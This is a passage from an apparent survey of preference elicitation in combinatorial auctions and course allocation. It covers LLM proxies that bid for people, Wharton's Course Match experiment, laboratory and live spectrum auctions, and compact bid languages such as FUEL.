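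The simulations need a lot of computing time. One simulated multi-region sale took a week on average on a single processor. *Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets* (2026), a follow-up in finance, keeps the same division of labour. A learned model chooses the questions, and the allocation depends only on reports and the lower bounds they imply. Answers in such markets can also reveal information about trading intentions, which counts of bits or queries don't measure.

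### Language models that answer for people

An heir who can't put a number on a bundle may still be able to say that she wants one refrigerator and anything that fits in a small flat. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as a proxy that turns such statements into bids. Each person's proxy keeps an XOR list of bundles and values. The auctioneer computes an allocation and prices from all the lists, and the proxies of dissatisfied people revise their lists until everyone is satisfied.

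Their benchmark is a classical proxy that asks a demand query and then applies the removal method for toolbox valuations to the answer. With six goods and three people per auction, it needed ten exchanges with each person to reach 75% efficiency. The language-model proxies did as follows:

- A proxy that only chose which value or demand query to ask also needed about ten.
- One that also guessed the values of all the bundles it hadn't asked about, and bid 75% of each guess, needed four.
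- One that also began with an open question needed two.

The saving comes mainly from the guesses, since choosing the questions more cleverly made no difference. The fivefold reduction also depends on counting a paragraph of free text as one exchange, the same as a single number.

An efficiency of 75% is far below the spectrum results. To raise it, Huang and colleagues switch to the classical proxy after ten calls and phase out the guesses. With this version, efficiency rises as quickly at first and the auction eventually reaches the best allocation, but learning a person's valuation exactly takes about ten more exchanges than with the classical proxy.

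The 27 "people" in these tests were also language models. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini wrote a description of each person's tastes, with some dollar values, for goods such as headphones, jams or electric scooters. It then assigned a value to each of the 64 bundles. The same model ran the proxies, so they may have guessed people's values well partly because it had also produced those values. A model from Google gave similar values when it read the same descriptions. That shows the descriptions are clear, but not that real buyers' preferences are as easy to describe or guess.

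*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to assigning university courses without payments. Students first fill in a form, making some mistakes, with a value for each course and adjustments for pairs of courses. Each student then writes one text about her preferences. A language model uses the text to answer about 300 comparison queries on her behalf, and a monotone-value network learns from both the form and these answers.

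The five-course bundle the network then chose was worth 19.3% more to the student, on average, than the one based on her form alone. In the same simulator, an earlier system gained 14.2% by asking the students themselves to make 20 comparisons. Despite the average gain, 26% of students ended up with a worse bundle.

The simulated students' numerical valuations came from a course-allocation simulator that reproduces the rate and size of mistakes in a laboratory experiment. Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B turned each valuation into a first-person text without numbers. All courses had unlimited seats, so students did not compete for them.

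The gain is sensitive to the settings. The language model answered about 72% of the comparisons correctly when it had to reason through a fixed template, and 60% without it, which left no significant gain. Soumalias and colleagues also simulated proxies with a chosen accuracy:

| Share of comparisons answered correctly | Change in the value of the student's bundle |
|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% |
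| 60% | +4.3% |
| 55% | −14.2% |

They prove that any accuracy above 50% makes the true valuation an optimal fit to the noisy answers. But 300 answers at 55% accuracy left students worse off than the form alone did, so the theorem is a poor guide to how accurate a proxy must be.

A text also helps more when students make larger mistakes on the form. The gain was 19.3% at the simulator's default error level, for which the system was tuned. It fell to 6.1% when the error settings were reduced by a tenth and to 3.9% when they were halved, and neither of these smaller gains was clearly different from zero. Both studies used small models from 2024. In a short trial, a stronger model answered more than 80% of comparisons correctly, so proxies built on current models would probably do better.

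### Generators, lies and fairness

Lubin and Seuken, who helped design the learned auctions, also helped write the test suite. The results depend partly on how well the model matches the generator of the test valuations. In the global-synergy sale, where a model with pairwise adjustments can represent every valuation exactly, the auction reached 100% efficiency with 100 questions. In the local-synergy sale, which such a model can't represent exactly, efficiency was slightly lower even with 500 questions.

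All the simulated valuations come from short formulas about regions, neighbours and tastes, and a model can learn them because they are regular. The sketching bounds show that no short model can capture every valuation to within a constant factor. Simulations can show that an auction works on regular valuations like those tested, but not whether telecom companies or siblings have such valuations.

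The spectrum and language-model tests measure efficiency with honest agents, but in the learned auctions a false report can change which questions the auctioneer asks. In the piano example, suppose the auction ends after the first round. The heir gets the desk, pays 100 under the VCG rule and gains 10. If she had reported 90 for the desk, the best allocation under the models would have given both goods to her brother, and the auctioneer would have asked her about the piano. If the auctioneer had also asked him about the desk, she would have got the piano for 100 and gained 100. She can't count on the auctioneer asking him that, and she could get the same result honestly by volunteering her value for the piano at the start.

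Brero and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium under two assumptions. An agent's answers must not affect the welfare that the others could reach without her, and the auction must find the best allocation when everyone is honest. To make the first assumption more plausible, the auctioneer also asks questions as if each agent in turn were absent. The second fails in the multi-region sale, where the best result is about 96% of the optimal welfare. In that sale, they also let one agent overbid using information that no real bidder would have, and she did not gain significantly. But they tested only one type of lie, which is weaker evidence than a proof that no lie is profitable.

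It is unclear what counts as a lie to a language-model proxy, because a person can exaggerate in free text without stating anything false. Huang and colleagues assume honest communication and leave strategic behaviour to later work.

None of these simulations tested for EF1 or maximin shares. The manipulation tests give some indication of how the gains were spread in the multi-region sale. When everyone was honest, the average surplus was 1,859 for a national agent, 14 for a regional one and 0.02 for a local one. Efficiency can be high despite such a split because welfare counts only the total. The course simulations had unlimited seats, so they could not test whether an allocation based on learned valuations stays fair when popular courses fill up.

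## Experiments with people and records of deployed systems

The simulated students and licence buyers had formulas that gave their exact value for any bundle. People have to work out what they want, express it in the format the designer offers, and decide when they have reported enough. In a laboratory, an experimenter can check their reports against other evidence of what they want, but records of live systems usually contain only the reports.

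### Students report their course preferences

Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, ran such a check in November 2011 with 132 MBA students at the Wharton School. The students took part in eight groups, each of which divided up 25 courses with three to five seats per course. A schedule had five courses, so about 50,000 schedules were possible.

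Every group used two procedures. In Wharton's existing auction, students bid points on individual courses and then traded. In the new procedure, students described their preferences once, and each received nearly the same budget of artificial money. A computer searched for prices at which there would be roughly enough seats to meet demand, then gave each student the schedule that ranked highest under her reported preferences among those she could afford.

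The form for the new procedure asked students to value each course they were interested in from 1 to 100, and counted every other course as 0. A student could also attach a positive or negative adjustment to any pair of courses. The computer valued a schedule by adding up its course values and adjustments. Suppose a student values each of three accounting courses at 90 but has a use for only one. An adjustment of −90 on each pair gives any two of them the correct value of 90, but gives all three a value of 270 − 270 = 0. This does no harm when the computer picks her schedule, because she doesn't want all three anyway, but her reported values could fail to show that she envies a classmate who gets them. To report that she wants at most one of ten courses, she would need 45 adjustments. Wharton's committee had considered adjustments for larger sets of courses and rejected them as too complicated.

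Students had ten minutes to fill in a form with room for 25 values and 300 adjustments. On average they valued 12 courses and made one adjustment, and at least half made no adjustments. The average report therefore contained about 14 numbers.

Budish and Kessler then showed each student up to 19 pairs of schedules and asked which she preferred. Of the 1,661 choices, 84% agreed with the student's report, and the share was 92% when she said her preference was strong. Most contradictions were small, with a median gap of 38 points, about a third of a favourite course's value. But three quarters of the students contradicted their reports at least once.

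Students found it harder to state how much they valued courses than to rank them. Suppose one schedule contains a student's first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth choices, and another contains her second, fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth. Her ranking alone puts the first schedule ahead. But if one schedule has her top two courses and her eighth to tenth choices, and the other has her third to seventh, which she prefers depends on how much more she values her top two than the rest. Contradictions were 21 percentage points more common in comparisons that depended on such amounts, which implies rates of roughly 32% and 11%. The gap was 15 points after Budish and Kessler allowed for how close the two schedules were in reported value.

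Some contradictions arose because the form didn't let students report certain preferences. Wharton staff suspected that students cared about having classes every day from Monday to Thursday, or about avoiding long gaps between classes. Contradictions were about six percentage points more common when only the schedule with the lower reported value had one of these features, though the difference was only marginally significant. Contradictions were no more common in the 87 comparisons where an adjustment applied than in the rest.

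The table compares the two procedures, first by the students' direct choices and then by their reports. To measure envy, Budish and Kessler compared each student's schedule with those of up to six classmates.

| Number of students | By direct choices | By reports |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred their schedule from the new procedure | 56 | 79 |
| Preferred their schedule from the auction | 42 | 35 |
| Same schedule from both, or no clear preference | 34 | 18 |
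| Less envy under the new procedure | 40 | 35 |
| Less envy under the auction | 23 | 4 |
| No envy under either | 65 | 93 |
| Equal envy under both | 4 | 0 |

The new procedure did better when judged by the students' own choices, despite their mistakes. Its lead on preferred schedules was small, and a lead that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the procedures were equally good. The corresponding figure for its lead in reducing envy was about 2%.

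The reports overstate the gain because the computer picks the affordable schedule with the highest reported value, and so tends to pick schedules the student overvalued by mistake. They also conceal envy, much as additive reports did in the refrigerator example. At least 28 students chose a classmate's schedule over their own although their reports implied that they envied nobody. Some of these choices may have been careless, since the students weren't playing for real courses. Budish and Kessler argue that carelessness would make the difference between the procedures harder to detect, so it can't explain why the new one did better. Budish later became a director and shareholder of Cognomos, the company to which Wharton transferred the new system's software.

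The course simulator in which Soumalias and colleagues tested language-model proxies in 2025 takes its error rates from this experiment.

### Bundles that agents never consider

In auction experiments, the experimenter usually assigns each participant values for bundles and pays her according to what she wins. This removes the work of figuring out one's own preferences, but it lets the experimenter calculate the maximum possible welfare exactly.

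Participants look at few of the bundles available to them. With 18 licences, an agent has 262,143 bundles to choose from. Scheffel, Ziegler and Bichler (2012), in *On the impact of package selection in combinatorial auctions*, compared three auction formats. In all three, participants settled on a small number of bundles early in the auction, and this reduced welfare more than their strategies or the auction rules did.

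One of the three formats was hierarchical package bidding, in which the seller decides in advance which bundles agents can bid on, such as single licences, regions and the whole country. Jacob, Scheffel and colleagues note in *Hierarchical Package Bidding* that this makes finding the winners very fast, and that it was the first combinatorial format the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used to sell spectrum. In Scheffel and colleagues' experiments, its results were similar to the clock auction's even where a sensible hierarchy was hard to design, though the clock auction had some advantage there.

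A short list of bids need not reduce welfare if it contains the right bundles. In *Ascending Prices and Package Bidding*, Kagel, Lien and Milgrom define "efficiency-relevant" bundles and show that an auction with rising prices finds the best allocation if agents bid aggressively on these bundles and losing agents bid up to their limits. The learned auctions are similarly designed to ask about the bundles that matter for finding a good allocation.

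### Twelve bundles or 2,400

In *Spectrum auction design*, Bichler, Goeree and colleagues (2014) sold the same goods under several sets of rules to measure the gains and losses from a shorter form. Four students competed for 24 licences in four bands of six. Licences within a band were identical, so there were 2,400 different bundles. If one licence in a band was worth 100, two were worth 320, three 450 and four 550. These are general valuations, not subadditive ones, because two licences in a band were worth more than twice as much as one. Values in different bands added up, so 24 numbers would describe a valuation exactly.

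Some students could bid on any of the 2,400 bundles and win at most one of their bids, as in the XOR language. Others had a compact form that allowed bids only on two, four or six licences within a band. They could win one bid in each band, which makes this an OR-of-XORs language with 12 possible bids. A third group bid on single licences at rising prices. Winners either paid their own bids or paid a reduced price, set no lower than losing agents' bids required. Efficiency was as follows:

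| Agents could bid on | Bidding | Winners pay their bids | Winners pay a reduced price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single licences | rising prices | 98.5% | – |
| 12 bundles | rising prices | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| 12 bundles | sealed bids | 94.3% | 97.2% |
| 2,400 bundles | clock auction | – | 89.3% |
| 2,400 bundles | sealed bids | 88.6% | 91.8% |

The full form lowered efficiency by about seven percentage points. Neither the payment rule nor the choice between rising prices and sealed bids made a significant difference.

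The full form did worse because students bid on so few bundles. In the sealed-bid auctions they bid on 2.4% of them, about 58 each, although they had 20 to 25 minutes and a spreadsheet that listed every bundle's value. The auctioneer counts a bundle without a bid as worth nothing. If four agents each name 2.4% of their bundles, the auctioneer can consider only about one in three million of the possible combinations, and often the named bundles don't fit together. Some licences therefore went unsold under the full form, up to 5% on average, and none did under the compact one. In the sealed-bid auctions with the compact form and reduced prices, students bid on all 12 bundles.

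The students in these auctions faced the same sets of values, so the comparison isolates the effect of the rules. It doesn't show that a short form is always better, because Bichler and colleagues knew where the complements were and designed the 12 bids around them. The compact form could not have expressed values that also depended on combinations across bands. Mayer and Shabalin (2013), in *Simplified Bid Languages*, also found that a simplified language was more efficient and raised more revenue than the clock auction. They co-authored the 2014 study, so this is not independent confirmation.

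Surprisingly, single-licence bids did best even though they leave agents open to the exposure problem. *Sealed-bid versus ascending spectrum auctions* cites a proof by Goeree and Lien that this problem makes agents reduce their demands in equilibrium. In the laboratory, students with high values took more exposure risk than students with low values, so most licences went to the right students. Bichler and colleagues don't expect this to hold everywhere, and they think nationwide carriers in countries with many regional licences, such as Canada and the United States, will insist on bids for bundles.

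Students rarely bid their exact values. In the sealed-bid auctions where winners paid their own bids, no bid equalled the student's true value. With reduced prices, 32% of bids on the compact form and 18% on the full form equalled it. Bids still rose almost in step with values, so most were close to truthful.

### Records from live auctions and websites

The bids in Britain's 2013 spectrum clock auction, which the regulator Ofcom released, look much like the laboratory data. Given the limits on how much spectrum one company could hold, each company could bid on about 750 bundles in the supplementary round. The companies bid on between 8 and 62 of them, or 1% to 8%. Bichler and colleagues think at least some of the other bundles were probably worth something to the companies.

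The British records can't show why the companies stopped there. A company might have left out a bundle because it was too much work to value, impossible to win at likely prices, or of no use to the company. In the laboratory, the experimenters could calculate how much value was lost because of missing bids, but nobody can do this for the British sale without knowing the companies' true values. Companies also have more time and staff than a student with 25 minutes, but they have no spreadsheet that gives the correct value of every bundle.

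Sometimes the seller limits the number of bids. In its spectrum auctions, some of which had more than 100 licences, Canada let each company submit at most 2,000 bids because finding the winners becomes too hard with more.

Spliddit's form did not let users adjust their values for pairs of goods. Lin and colleagues report, from data published by Caragiannis and co-authors, that more than 95% of Spliddit's cases involved at most three agents, the range in which procedures with few questions have the strongest guarantees. The ten siblings with 1,400 goods were a rare exception. Pairwise adjustments would have given each of them 979,300 more boxes to consider.

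Spliddit's records can't show whether additive values suited its users, because users could report only additive values. The records also cover only people who chose to use the site.

Wharton adopted the new course procedure in autumn 2013 under the name Course Match, and Columbia Business School now uses it too. Wharton kept the form from the experiment and trained students to judge how strongly they preferred one course to another, which had caused the most difficulty. In the laboratory, students could view the ten schedules that ranked highest on their current report. Wharton lengthened this list so that students could also check schedules they were more likely to get.

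The available data from before and after the change are favourable:

| | Last year of the auction | First year of Course Match |
|---|---|---|
| Students with none of the 20 most popular courses | 32% | 13% |
| Students with three or more of them | 5% | 0% |
| Satisfied with their schedule | 45% | 64% |
| Thought the system allowed a fair allocation | 28% | 65% |

These figures compare different students in different years, and the allocation rule, the form and the training all changed at once. They don't measure how accurate the reports were, and a student with no popular courses may not have wanted any. Budish and Kessler wanted to survey students' true preferences in the auction's last year, to compare what the two procedures would have given them, but Wharton feared that the survey would confuse students.

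### Bid languages built for one market

*Taming the Communication and Computation Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions* (Bichler, Milgrom and Schwarz, 2023) also builds a form around known complements, but for a far larger sale. In 2019, satellite companies proposed a private sale of US spectrum with 14 licences in each of 406 areas, so the number of possible bundles has 478 digits. The proposed bid language was called FUEL (Flexible Use and Efficient Licensing).

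An agent using FUEL first makes one all-or-nothing offer for a base bundle, then states how the price changes if she gets more or fewer licences in an area. Suppose she offers $200 for two licences in each of two areas. In the first area, she would pay $90 less for one licence, $100 more for three and $170 more for four. If the auctioneer gives her four licences there and two in the other area, she pays $370. Adjustments for different areas are added together, so with ten areas and four adjustments in each, a base price and 40 adjustments cover almost ten million bundles. Pricing every bundle in the whole sale this way takes 5,685 numbers.

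The base bundle lets bidders express complements. A nationwide carrier can bid for two licences in every area and offer no discounts for losing the big cities, so it never wins a network without them. A company can submit several such groups of bids. It wins either one nationwide group or a collection of local groups, with at most one in each of 170 larger regions. These restrictions make it easier to find the winners, because most of the problem splits into separate regions.

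FUEL assumes that adjustments in one area don't depend on what happens in another. Bichler, Milgrom and Schwarz defend this by arguing that a company with too little spectrum in an area can put up more masts there, and that the total cost of doing so tends to be the sum of the costs in each area.

The FCC rejected the private sale in 2020 and ran its usual clock auction, which took bids on licences area by area, so the evidence on FUEL comes from simulations. With ten nationwide and 1,000 local companies submitting seven groups of bids each, an ordinary desktop computer found the winners in about four minutes on average. When the same companies submitted XOR bids instead, welfare reached 94.5% of FUEL's with seven bids each and 95.7% with 15. Those simulations favoured FUEL because they drew the companies' values in its own format. In a test that favoured XOR, each company valued only 10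 or 25 listed bundles, and FUEL lost 2% to 4% of the welfare.

The clock auction did as well as FUEL when licences in different areas didn't complement one another. When a company lost 30% of the value of a scattered bundle, the clock auction reached about 80% of FUEL's welfare, and when it lost 70%, about 57%. In the laboratory, by contrast, separate bids on single licences did best despite strong complements. The simulated companies bid for whatever looked most profitable at current prices, ignoring the risk of getting only part of it, whereas the students adjusted to that risk. The simulated sale also had 5,684 licences, compared with 24 in the laboratory, so it is unclear how far the students' caution would carry over.

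Goetzendorff, Bichler and colleagues (2015) designed a compact bidding language for television advertising, where a sale can include hundreds of slots. *Package Bids in Combinatorial Electricity Auctions* compares US power auctions, which often use purpose-built forms with separate entries for costs such as starting up a plant, with European day-ahead and intraday markets, which let agents submit lists of XOR bids. A list works for any technology, which suits newcomers such as large consumers who can shift their demand. A purpose-built form has to be redesigned if it doesn't fit the costs of new agents.

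### Whether real valuations are additive

Two findings seem to support additive reports. At least half of the Wharton students made no adjustments, and the bundle bids in Canada's 2014 spectrum auction were close to additive. Bichler, Milgrom and Schwarz found that a linear formula, a fixed amount plus a price for each licence, reproduced most companies' bids almost exactly.

But neither finding is strong evidence. The students who made no adjustments may have had additive preferences, but they may also have run out of time or wanted something the form couldn't express, such as a schedule without long gaps. As for Canada, suppose a company needs both licences A and B for a bundle to be worth anything, values that pair at 10, and values each further licence at 1. If it bids only on bundles that contain both, a linear formula fits every bid perfectly, although A without B is worth nothing to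 the company. The fit shows that a single FUEL group, which has the same structure, could represent the bids, but it doesn't show that the company's valuation is additive.

Other observations suggest strong complements. Bichler and colleagues report that in most European auctions, two licences in the 800 MHz band were often worth far more than twice as much as one. A bidder's values can show such complements within a band and still add up across areas, so the European and Canadian observations don't necessarily conflict.

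Spectrum licences and course schedules are also poor guides to how heirs value the contents of an estate. Two comparison queries can reveal some departures from additivity among household goods. For example, an heir may prefer a refrigerator to a chair, but prefer the chair to a second refrigerator when asked to suppose she already owns one. No additive valuation fits both answers. Spliddit's form had no such questions, and Budish and Kessler chose their pairs of schedules to measure envy and reporting errors.
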